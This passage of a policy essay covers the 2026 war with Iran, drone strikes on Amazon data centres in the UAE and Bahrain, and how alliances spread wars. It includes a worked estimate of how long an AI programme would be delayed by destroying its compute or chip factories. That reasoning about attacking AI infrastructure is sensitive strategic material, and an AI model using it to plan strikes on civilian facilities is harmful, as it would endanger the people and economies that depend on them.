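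By 7 April the war had killed at least 3,636 people in Iran, including 1,701 civilians. On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in the town of Minab and killed 168 people, most of them children. A preliminary American investigation reportedly found that the United States had fired the missile using outdated targeting information.

The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 7 April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The agreement collapsed within weeks, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Gulf oil exports, and the United States bombed Iran in response. The two countries exchanged strikes again in September. By early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait.

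The nuclear dispute that led to the war had meanwhile become secondary in the talks, because both governments found the new dispute the war had created over the strait more urgent. In May the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the strait had to reopen first and that serious talks about enrichment would follow, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*.

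### What remains of the nuclear programme

Trump said the strikes of June 2025 had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment facilities. His administration's National Security Strategy, published later in 2025, says the strikes "significantly degraded" Iran's nuclear programme, while its National Defense Strategy of 2026 says they "obliterated" it. The IAEA estimated that they had delayed the programme by only months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

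These assessments partly measure different things, damage to the plants and delay to the programme. The bombs destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. But a country that still has its uranium and its engineers might resume work elsewhere fairly quickly, so destroying a plant can set the programme back by only months.

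Iran does not seem to have rebuilt at the old sites. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November 2025 that Iran was not enriching uranium. On 28 October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025 (quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026).

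If Iran has not resumed enrichment anywhere, the interruption has lasted well over a year, much longer than the IAEA's estimate. The estimate could still be right, because it concerned how soon Iran could recover, not how soon it would choose to. Fear of another attack may have kept the engineers away. American intelligence agencies thought that before the second war began, Iran intended to try to recover, and it may have done some work at sites nobody is monitoring.

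The uranium is a bigger unknown. Before the attack Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. The IAEA says this would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, or about 44 kg each. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the stockpile could therefore leave enough for one bomb. Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount of the stockpile was probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. Inspectors cannot confirm this, and they have also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

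IAEA inspectors worked at Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025. On 12 June Iran told them about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and they planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that September, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month.

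On 15 November Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that inspectors would be there to find out how well American weapons had worked. This is a convenient excuse but also a reasonable worry, because a detailed report on which tunnels had collapsed would help anyone planning another attack. Debs and Monteiro thought Saddam Hussein had a similar reason to obstruct inspectors before 2003.

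It is also too early to say whether the attacks made Iran's leaders more determined to build a bomb, as the raid on Osirak seems to have done in Iraq. In May 2026 Iran threatened to speed up its nuclear programme (Butt 2026, *Iran-US war latest*). A month later, in the memorandum, it repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. Because there are no inspectors at the sites, outsiders have little evidence beyond these statements.

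### Why a second campaign followed

The second war began eight months after the American strikes of June 2025, partly because those strikes had left the problem unsolved. Iran still had its scientists, probably still had most of its uranium, and apparently wanted to recover. Its enemies also knew less about the programme than before they bombed it. Grossi said on 2 March 2026 that the IAEA had no evidence of a structured programme to build nuclear weapons, but by then his inspectors could not look in the places where such evidence might be. Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts that a government will sometimes attack without proof in these conditions.

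Iran's weakness was probably just as important. The House of Commons Library judged that when the attack came, Iran's government was arguably at its weakest for some years. Earlier fighting had damaged its air defences and the armed groups it supported, and it had just put down mass protests. This weakness might not have lasted. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Iran had been repairing its missile sites after the strikes of 2024 and 2025 and seeking Russian and Chinese equipment. That gave anyone who wanted to fight Iran a reason to attack soon, whatever was happening to the uranium. Iran's mild response to the American strikes in 2025 may also have led Washington to expect another mild response the next time.

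It is too simple to say that the first campaign failed and that its failure led to the second. If nuclear delay had been the only aim, more of those 10,000 strikes would probably have hit nuclear sites, although some of what remained was probably too deep underground to reach.

Even so, if a strike only delays a programme, the attacker must decide whether to strike again when the delay ends. In the worked example of a limited strike, one strike cost 0.1 and had an expected benefit of 0.4 if the damage lasted for the whole second period. If the damage lasted for only a quarter of the period, the attacker would need four strikes to get the same benefit, and their total cost of 0.4 would cancel it out. That assumes every strike costs the same, but in Iran the second campaign cost far more than the first.

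By December 2026 Israel and the United States were discussing a third round of attacks on Iran. The Associated Press reported that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been close to ordering new attacks but held off when he could not get American support. Netanyahu's office called the report fake news. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a new government.

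Each attack also makes a negotiated settlement harder. Pezeshkian says Iran has been attacked three times while negotiating, and his government wants a guarantee against further attacks and compensation for the damage, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. Washington has no obvious way to give a guarantee that Iran would believe. This is Fearon's commitment problem from the weaker side, because Iran has little reason to give up its uranium if it expects to be bombed anyway.

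### Who was attacked and who joined in

Iran could do little damage to the United States directly, so it attacked the countries that hosted American forces. It struck American bases in Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as well as airports, oil facilities and Amazon data centres in the Gulf. In the early weeks it aimed more than 40% of its missiles and drones at the UAE alone. Iran attacked the Gulf states even though their governments had publicly advised against the war.

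Iran also answered attacks on its territory by hitting similar targets abroad. After Israel bombed an Iranian natural gas facility on 18 March, Iran retaliated against energy sites in Qatar and Saudi Arabia, neither of which had taken part in the Israeli raid. A country can therefore be attacked because it has the same kind of facility as the one another country bombed.

The Gulf states mostly defended themselves and avoided openly joining the attackers. Butt cites a Reuters report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that Saudi Arabia secretly struck Iran in retaliation, and mentions reports that the UAE did too. Yet in May Saudi Arabia reportedly refused to let the United States use its territory and airspace for an operation to get ships out of the strait, and Trump paused the operation two days after announcing it. The Saudis seem to have been willing to retaliate against Iran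 but not to help the United States start a new operation. Qatar, which Iran had attacked in both campaigns, became one of the main mediators, along with Pakistan.

Iran's partners joined at different times. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon, had not fired at Israel for more than a year, including during the June 2025 war. It resumed firing on 2 March 2026, citing Khamenei's death and Israel's continuing operations in Lebanon. Israel responded with a large offensive that displaced more than a million people, although the Lebanese government had opposed Hezbollah's attacks and banned its military activities. In Iraq, Iran-backed groups attacked American targets, and the United States and its partners struck the groups.

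The Houthis, who control north-western Yemen with Iranian support, stayed out of the war in its first weeks. They entered in July in a dispute with Saudi Arabia, after airstrikes attributed to the Saudis forced a flight from Iran to divert. The Congressional Research Service reported in September that they had closed a second strait, the Bab al-Mandeb, to ships linked to Saudi Arabia.

Russia and China did not fight for Iran, and neither had a treaty obligation to. Both condemned the American attack. Russia reportedly gave Iran intelligence on targets and advice on using drones, and it earned more from its own oil because prices had risen. China kept buying Iranian oil. Both could have vetoed the Security Council's 11 March resolution condemning Iran's attacks on its neighbours, but they abstained. A great power can apparently give a partner useful help in a war while refusing to take risks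 for it.

Britain's position is the best documented among NATO members. In his *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Keir Starmer told Parliament that staying out of the first strikes had been "deliberate". But on 1 March, one day after the war began, he had agreed to let American forces use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles at their source. On 20 March the government extended this permission to strikes on sites that Iran was using to attack ships. Britain also sent a warship to Cyprus, four more jets to Qatar, and air defences to Bahrain, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Iran targeted British bases in Bahrain, Qatar and Cyprus.

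Britain described its actions as self-defence and never bombed Iran itself, but within three weeks it went from refusing to take part to supporting American attacks on Iranian missile sites. Its government took each step in response to an Iranian attack or threat. A state can be drawn into a war this way without ever deciding to join it. France also limited itself to defence, and lost a soldier. Iranian fire reportedly reached Turkey, another NATO member, but NATO did not enter the war as an alliance.

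### What the war used up

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that American operations had cost $38 billion by 1 August 2026. An earlier count, to the end of June, was $33.4 billion, including $22.3 billion for munitions.

The fighting also used up missiles, which are harder to replace than money. A think tank estimated in April that the United States had used about a third of its pre-war Tomahawks, a quarter of its JASSMs (long-range air-launched missiles) and more than half of its Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. That estimate predates the fighting of July and September. In September an inspector general's report relayed a Pentagon assessment that found "strategic inventory shortfalls" and bottlenecks in resupply. Trump claimed "virtually unlimited" supplies of "Mid to High Grade Ammunition" that month, but the Pentagon's assessment deserves more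 weight, because a defence ministry gains little by telling its enemies that it is short of missiles.

The United States would need the same interceptors to protect Japan and South Korea. If it attacked Chinese AI facilities with conventional missiles, it would probably use Tomahawks and JASSMs, and then need Patriots and THAADs to defend its allies against China's response. A long war against Iran makes both the attack and the defense harder. It also weakens extended deterrence, since an ally in Asia may reasonably wonder whether the United States has enough interceptors left to defend it.

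Allies also have to consider what happens to countries that host American bases. Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at these bases across the Middle East. After Iran reportedly destroyed much of the American naval base in Bahrain, the US Navy had to move its supply routes to Diego Garcia, an island more than 2,000 miles to the south. The Pentagon is reportedly considering keeping fewer forces in the region or moving some further west.

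### A target without nuclear weapons

Iran was in many ways an easy country to attack. It had no nuclear weapons and no great power bound to fight for it, and the attackers soon controlled the air over much of its territory. The war still spread widely, because American forces were within Iran's range and it needed no allies to strike them. An attack on China would probably spread in the same way, since China has far more missiles than Iran and could reach American bases in Japan and South Korea.

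The restraint of Russia and China is a much less useful guide, because both were deciding how much to risk for another country. If the United States bombed data centres in China, the Chinese government would be deciding how to respond to an attack on its own country. The Iran case also does not show whether an American president would order such an attack. Trump could call for the overthrow of Iran's government without risking nuclear retaliation against American cities, but no president could do the same with China's.

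An attack confined to Chinese data centres would look more like the American strikes of June 2025 than the war of 2026, and Washington would presumably describe it as limited. China's leaders would have to decide whether to believe that. The United States said in June 2025 that its strikes on Iran were not about regime change, but eight months later it joined a war that began with the killing of Iran's supreme leader.

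## What attacks on data centres show, and whether destroying hardware would stop an AI programme

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing provider. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

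### What the drones damaged

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three zones with their own power and cooling. If one building fails, others nearby normally take over its work without customers noticing. But the zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, as AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains. AWS had planned for floods and power cuts rather than drones. The Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and one zone in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some of the buildings.

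Rented servers, storage and databases failed, disrupting the companies that relied on them, including several of the UAE's biggest banks, two payments firms and Careem, a taxi and delivery app. Few people elsewhere in the world would have noticed.

How long a customer was offline depended largely on whether it could move its services to another region. Careem switched regions overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. On 30 April Amazon said repairs to the damaged regions would take several more months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted.

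The situation at AWS's Bahrain region worsened because the attacks continued. More drone activity followed in late March, and a fire broke out at the start of April. The loss of a second zone that month took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AWS admitted on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already restored their systems elsewhere from backups. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

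The attacks may have caused these long outages without destroying many computers. Centrum.cz describes an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, that listed 14 racks of servers out of action and five more affected at the worst-hit building in Dubai. A large data centre holds hundreds of racks or more. If the document's count is complete, most of the delay came from repairing the building, drying it out and restoring the cooling during a war.

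### Iran's reasons, and what remains disputed

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Revolutionary Guard had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American armed forces use AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but Georgia Tech notes that this work usually runs on a separate, secure AWS cloud. An Air Force contractor told reporters that classified work stays in facilities reserved for the United States, although some contractors' data may have been at the damaged sites. AWS declined to comment.

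*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that Iran very probably did not know whether either enemy used these sites for military work, so it could not have been confident of doing much military damage. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations offered a more convincing motive in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). She thinks Iran attacked civilian infrastructure to show that it had many ways to make a war expensive.

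It isn't clear that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says the damage there seems to have been indirect and leaves open what the intended target was. Iran's statement doesn't settle the matter, because a government that damages something valuable by accident has good reason to say it did so deliberately. Accounts of the UAE strikes differ on a smaller point. AWS said drones struck two sites directly, but the internal document reportedly describes one of the two as an indirect hit with a minor fire.

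Later claims have even weaker support. In April the Guard said it had hit a data centre in Dubai linked to Oracle, another American cloud company. In July it said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that nobody could independently verify the July claim. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* later treated the strike as fact, but attributed the claim of destruction to Iranian state media. Even if the missiles hit, Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April.

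The Guard also threatened other companies. On 31 March it named 18, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42, and said it would hit one of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran. Its stated reason, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, was that American technology and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aided attacks on Iran.

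### A wartime attack on services

Iran wanted to punish companies for helping its enemies fight, not to keep a rival from building a better AI, and nothing suggests that its attacks delayed one. The customers known to have lost service were ordinary businesses, and Amazon had dozens of other regions. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that companies prefer to answer users' requests from nearby data centres, because distance slows the reply, but can train models almost anywhere. An attack on a regional cloud hub is therefore a poor way to interrupt training.

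The decision to attack was also much easier than it would have been in peacetime. American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing Iran, so Iranian leaders did not have to consider whether hitting a data centre would start a war, and Washington did not have to decide whether to go to war over the attack.

The attack is still evidence that such buildings are hard to defend. They are huge, and their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders on foot. One person quoted by Axios asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Owners can add jamming equipment, nets or interceptors, or build underground, but Brookings doubts that even expensive defences would reliably withstand a long campaign by cheap drones.

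EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, though some developers' boards have become more cautious. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its expected share of a giant campus in Abu Dhabi by September, but that plan was already well over a year old, so the war may not be the main reason for the delay.

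They have also begun to adapt in ways that would make the next attack less effective. The UAE is considering spreading most of that campus across the country. Oracle is adding data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is reluctant to say where they all are, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Oracle also offers customers a "digital embassy", its term for moving a government's or company's systems to another country in an emergency while keeping them under the same control.

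### What an attacker would have to destroy, and what would survive

Leading compute is mostly in the United States, much of it in very large sites. Companies keep building larger ones because training a frontier model works best when the chips are close together and tightly linked. Brookings stresses that a single site can hold a great deal of value and that a lost training cluster would be slow and expensive to replace. A company that lost its main training site would suffer far more than Amazon did in the Gulf.

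Several American companies train models near the frontier, and they do not all use the same data centre. A strike on one company's site might delay that company by a year but the country by only a few weeks, if a domestic competitor was close behind.

To stop a particular AI project, an attacker would also have to know which data centres were being used for it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, pointed out to EnterpriseAM that data centres are on Google Maps. From outside, though, one that is training the next model may look like one that is answering customers' questions, and a company can switch chips from one job to the other. If RUSI is right, Iran attacked without knowing what its targets were used for.

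Replacing a destroyed site might take between 13 months, as at Abilene, and 24 months, which is more usual in America. Rebuilding might be quicker than building a new site, since the owner would already have permits and perhaps a working grid connection. Spare parts would also help. But those figures are for peacetime, and repairs in the Gulf have taken much longer under continued attack. There is also little spare capacity to use in the meantime, especially for the armed forces in wartime.

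The model itself would probably survive, because the company could keep copies of the weights elsewhere. AWS customers with backups in another region recovered their data, while those whose only copy was in Bahrain lost it permanently. An AI company has a reason to keep fewer backups than a bank, because each extra copy of its weights is another that a spy could steal. But one well-guarded copy stored far away would be enough to preserve the model.

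To resume its AI programme from a saved model, the company would still need a great many chips to run the model for millions of users, or to run thousands of copies to do research, and more to train its successor. But its engineers would still know how to do all this, and while waiting for replacements, they could find ways to do more with the chips they had left.

### A simple estimate of the delay

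Suppose an attack destroys half the compute of the leading American AI project and the company takes 24 months to replace it. Suppose also that the project's progress is proportional to its compute. It then works at half speed for two years and does only one year's work, so the attack delays it by 12 months. In general,

delay = share of compute lost × months needed to replace it.

If China was seven months behind and kept going at its old pace, it would end up five months ahead.

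The result changes a lot if the United States can move surviving compute to the project. Suppose the leading project used a fifth of the country's AI compute, and the attack destroyed half of the country's total, including half of the project's share. The surviving compute would be more than twice what the project used before. If the government or the market took two months to bring the project back to its original level, it would run at half speed for that time and lose only one month of work.

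| Assumptions | American delay | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the project's compute lost, 24 months to replace | 12 months | China 5 months ahead |
| A quarter lost, 24 months to replace | 6 months | United States 1 month ahead |
| Half lost, 13 months to replace | 6.5 months | United States 2 weeks ahead |
| Half lost, but the project takes over other surviving compute after 2 months | 1 month | United States 6 months ahead |

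The ability to reassign compute therefore matters most in this example. It cuts the delay by more than nine-tenths, while halving the damage or nearly halving the rebuilding time cuts it by about half. To cause a delay of about a year despite reassignment, an attacker would have to destroy roughly 90% of all American AI compute. The project would then have only half the compute it had before, even if it took everything that remained.

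Reassignment would be harder than this in practice. The surviving chips would be of different kinds and in different places, which would seriously hamper one enormous training run but matter less for running many copies of a finished model. Hospitals and banks would lose computing they were paying for, and the owners would object, but a government whose data centres had just been bombed would probably override them. A strike could even leave the leading project with more compute than before, if it frightened the government into giving one company the computing capacity that several used to share.

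The estimate also assumes that the project is far from its goal. If only six months of full-speed work remained, the project would take 12 months at half speed, so the attack would delay it by six months rather than 12. If three months of work remained, the delay would be three months. A strike therefore gains less time the closer the project is to completion. This is a problem for the attacker, because the evidence that a rival is about to build something dangerous will usually be best near the end. Bas and Coe's model has a similar tension.

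Progress may not be proportional to compute. If good ideas matter more than experiments, a project that loses half its chips will lose less than half its speed. But if AI systems are doing most of the research, they need chips too, and the project could slow down by half or more.

The table also assumes that China keeps up its pace after American progress slows. If China depends on following American work as much as ChinaTalk estimated, its lag would be 13 to 14 months, and even a 12-month American delay might not put it ahead. The actual lag would probably be between seven and 14 months, since China would keep whatever it had already learned.

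All of this applies to a Chinese attack on American AI. If the United States attacked Chinese AI and delayed it by 12 months, the American lead would grow from seven months to 19. That lead would be decisive only if AI could deliver a decisive advantage within that time.

### Chip factories

The estimate above treats a country's compute as fixed, but compute has been growing quickly. Suppose it doubles every year, an attack destroys half of it, and new chips and data centres keep arriving on schedule. The country regains its old total after seven months. It reaches twice that total about four months later than it would have without the attack, and four times that total about two months later. As long as chip factories keep producing, the loss of existing data centres matters less over time.

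Stopping the supply of new chips would instead cause a delay that grew over time. The country would lose almost nothing in the first few weeks, because its existing data centres would keep running. After that, each month without new chips would put it another month behind schedule. Losing its chip factories would therefore slow a country in a race that had years to run, but would do little to a project that already had the chips it needed.

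Three years is a plausible figure. TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Its factories at home were intact, and it could send experienced engineers from them. Replacing several damaged factories at once could take longer, with suppliers short of machines and some engineers perhaps dead or cut off.

China would also suffer if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. The American chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere are mostly made in Taiwan, and the same factories make chips for phones, cars and other products that China's economy depends on. Brookings uses Taiwan as an imperfect analogy for what might happen if too much AI infrastructure ended up in one foreign region, but thinks AI infrastructure is unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking is.

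The shared loss would probably discourage an attack meant only to slow American AI, but less so if China's leaders care mainly about relative position. American companies would lose most of their new supply, while China would keep its small domestic production, which would then account for a much larger share of the chips still being made. As Mueller pointed out about strikes on data centres, a state that is behind might accept such a shared loss. But the United States would start with most of the world's existing compute, so its lead would shrink slowly.

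A blockade or invasion of Taiwan, even for reasons unrelated to an AI race, could also stop production at the factories. It would also raise the question of what the United States has promised Taiwan.

### Easier or harder than stopping a bomb?

An AI programme may well be easier to set back than a nuclear programme. Iran put centrifuges inside a mountain and probably kept much of its enriched uranium in tunnels, but the largest AI data centres are much harder to hide or bury. Iran can also store enriched uranium for years, whereas an AI project needs power and working chips every day, and its chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear.

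Delays may also matter more for AI than they did for Iran's nuclear programme. A six-month delay made little difference to whether Iran could eventually build a bomb, but it could change which side finishes first in an AI race where the leader is six to nine months ahead.

But destroying hardware might not stop an AI programme, because its owner may have the money to replace it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. That would pay for eleven of the $20 billion facilities in the Axios example. Unlike Iraq after it lost Osirak, a company that lost a data centre could also rent space in another, if it could find any, and load a saved copy of its model.

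The attacked country might also try harder afterwards, as Iraq did. If its government spread the project across protected sites, a second strike would be harder and foreign inspection less likely. An attacker hoping to gain time for safety research or negotiation might find the other side using that time to build a more secretive programme.

On balance, an AI programme looks easier to interrupt than a nuclear programme but harder to keep from recovering. One successful attack might gain an attacker several months, and perhaps a year or more if it caught the other side unprepared. To prevent a recovery, the attacker would have to keep hitting new data centres as they opened. Amazon's Bahrain region shows that repeated attacks can keep a site offline for months, but the region was a small part of Amazon's network, and Bahrain was not fighting back against Iran. A similar campaign against the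 United States or China would be an open war with a nuclear power.

A determined attacker would find targets in more than one country, since Chinese companies rent compute abroad and American companies are building data centres in the Gulf. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, has warned that as armed forces rely more on drones and other robotic systems, even a local war could become regional or global, because each side would want to hit the distant data centres that help control those systems.

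## How alliances spread wars and how they prevent them

An attack on a data centre in Malaysia or Norway would involve the host country because it would take place on that country's territory. Alliances can also bring in countries that nobody has attacked. But they can prevent an attack too, since a state has less reason to start one if it expects to fight its target's allies as well. Political scientists have argued for decades over which effect is stronger.

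### Entrapment and abandonment

A government that promises full support to an ally in a crisis risks entrapment in the ally's war. If it holds back, it risks abandonment when it needs help itself. Reducing one risk usually increases the other, a problem Glenn Snyder (1984) called the alliance security dilemma in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*.

The government also has to think about the enemy. A firm public promise is the best way to deter an attacker, but it gives the ally less reason to be careful. A vague promise gives the government more influence over the ally, which can't take help for granted, but the attacker may conclude that no help will come. Glenn Snyder thinks a government that mixes firmness with restraint may do better than one that commits itself clearly either way. It may also do worse, because its ally and its enemy can both misread an ambiguous message.

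Japan would face this dilemma if the United States decided to bomb Chinese AI facilities. It might lose American protection later if it refused the use of its bases, and it could expect Chinese missile strikes if it agreed. Rubin argues that a state may justifiably break its promise to defend an ally when it reasonably expects the ally to entrap it very soon and has no way to make this less likely. This exception could well apply to an ally that was about to start a war over data centres.

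### When a state cannot afford its partner's defeat

Some governments have felt they had no choice but to join a war. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) call this chain-ganging, because if one member of a chain gang falls off a cliff, the others are dragged over too. When there are several great powers of similar strength, each may depend so heavily on its ally that the ally's defeat would leave it exposed. It then can't restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out, because both know it would have to join.

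The opposite mistake is buck-passing, in which each state leaves the fighting to others and an aggressor defeats its victims one at a time. Christensen and Snyder argue that European powers chain-ganged before 1914 but passed the buck in the 1930s because their leaders changed their minds about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. In 1914 they expected quick, decisive offensives, so they thought an ally might lose the war before help arrived. After the First World War they expected attacks to bog down and thought they could safely wait. Stalin assumed that France would hold out for a long time, and asked his colleagues "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" when it collapsed in 1940.

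Leaders expected attackers to have the advantage in 1914, when defenders did, and underestimated how much easier attacking had become by 1940. A belief that AI would make wars short could similarly pull allies in faster, even if it was false. If Japanese leaders thought that China could use AI to cripple American forces in the Pacific within days, waiting to see how the fighting went would seem dangerous. If they shared Fearon's guess that AI will help defenders more than attackers, they would have more time to decide.

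Chain-ganging should be less of a problem when there are only two superpowers, because neither needs its allies to survive. The United States and China are closer to that situation than Europe was in 1914. But American AI depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, so the United States might feel more tied to these places than a superpower normally would. *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* (Richey, 2020) treats the region as having several major powers, and expects American allies there to lose their chances to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

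### Emboldened allies, reputations and bases

Even before a war starts, a promise of support can lead an ally to take more risks, as generous insurance can lead a driver to. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that wants fewer American commitments, argues that guarantees can turn allies into "reckless drivers". *Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013) also argues that some alliances make a member more likely to start a conflict, and adds that states that want peace sometimes form such alliances anyway, knowing the risk. They may do so because they have more influence over an ally than over other states.

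A government may also fight for a country it never promised to defend, because it fears its allies will otherwise stop trusting it. Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, gives the Korean War as an example. The United States had no alliance with South Korea when the North invaded in 1950, but the National Security Council wrote that year that failing to draw the line would gravely handicap American efforts to maintain alliances. Lind also cites Daryl Press, who concluded that the Kennedy administration risked war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 mainly because it was convinced that doing nothing would destroy its credibility over Berlin.

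The United States has no treaty duty to defend Malaysia, but an American president might feel obliged to respond to an attack on data centres there in order to reassure Japan and South Korea.

Military bases can spread a war without any government deciding to honour a promise to an ally, as they did in the Gulf in 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that modern surveillance and targeting have made overseas bases increasingly vulnerable. It also argues that bases can antagonise opponents, encourage the host country to take risks and tempt American leaders to use the forces stationed there, though it accepts that they sometimes deter attacks.

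The Atlantic Council's *Entangling Alliances* (2022) reports that standing alliances are multiplying, adding members, and deepening their cooperation. Its author admits that he predicted the opposite in 2004.

A new alliance can even provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. The alliance adds the ally's forces to a state's own, so an enemy may want to attack before the agreement takes effect. This is the commitment problem again, and the danger is greatest when the shift in power is large and fast. A concession to the enemy can sometimes solve the problem. In 1990 negotiators offered the Soviet Union substantial loans, among other things, and it accepted the inclusion of former East Germany in NATO. A pact that suddenly gave a weak country access to the best American AI might need a similar concession to China.

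### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. On 5 July Germany gave Austria-Hungary the "blank cheque", a promise of support even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered general mobilisation two days later. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. When German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, Britain declared war on Germany.

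Several of these mechanisms operated in the weeks before the First World War. German support emboldened Austria-Hungary. Germany gave that support partly because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Russian leaders had backed down in a Balkan crisis in 1909 and feared that doing so again would damage their reputation.

Germany's war plan then made the conflict much larger. An earlier army chief, the elder Moltke, had planned to support Austria-Hungary with a limited attack on Russia while defending against France, which might have kept the war in eastern Europe. Alfred von Schlieffen, who became army chief in 1891, believed France would easily overrun those defences and that Germany would therefore have to defeat France first. Under his plan, any war with Russia over the Balkans would begin with an invasion in the west. It also left few German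 troops facing Russia early in the war, so Germany needed Austria-Hungary even more.

France had meanwhile moved closer to Russia. Russia had given it only lukewarm support in a crisis with Germany over Morocco in 1911, and afterwards French leaders worried more about abandonment than entrapment. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". According to Christensen and Snyder, some French officials even thought it desirable for a war to start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to fight. Russia was just as afraid of losing France. In August 1914 it invaded East Prussia before its army was ready, and the Germans destroyed a Russian army of a hundred thousand men at Tannenberg.

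Historians dispute much of this account. Fritz Fischer's work on German war aims suggested that Germany wanted a war, in which case its ally did not drag it into one. Christensen and Snyder reply that even Fischer's followers accept that Germany did not want a world war and stumbled into it while trying to make itself secure. Both claims could be true if German leaders were willing to risk a smaller war and the alliances made it bigger. John Keiger argues that Poincaré was not warlike, which weakens the claim that France pushed Russia towards war.

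Historians also disagree about whether Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, could have averted the war by taking a clear position earlier. A clear promise to fight might have encouraged France and Russia, while a clear refusal might have encouraged Germany. He warned Germany plainly only when it was too late to affect its decisions. Glenn Snyder reports that Luigi Albertini thought an earlier clear position could have averted the war, while A. J. P. Taylor disagreed.

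Formal treaties only partly explain which side countries took in the First World War. Russia had no treaty that required it to defend Serbia. Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality but had not promised to fight for France. Italy was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary, yet it stayed out in 1914 and joined the other side in 1915. Someone predicting the two sides from the treaties alone would have made several mistakes, and the same could happen after a strike on a rival's AI capacity.

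### Allies that hold each other back

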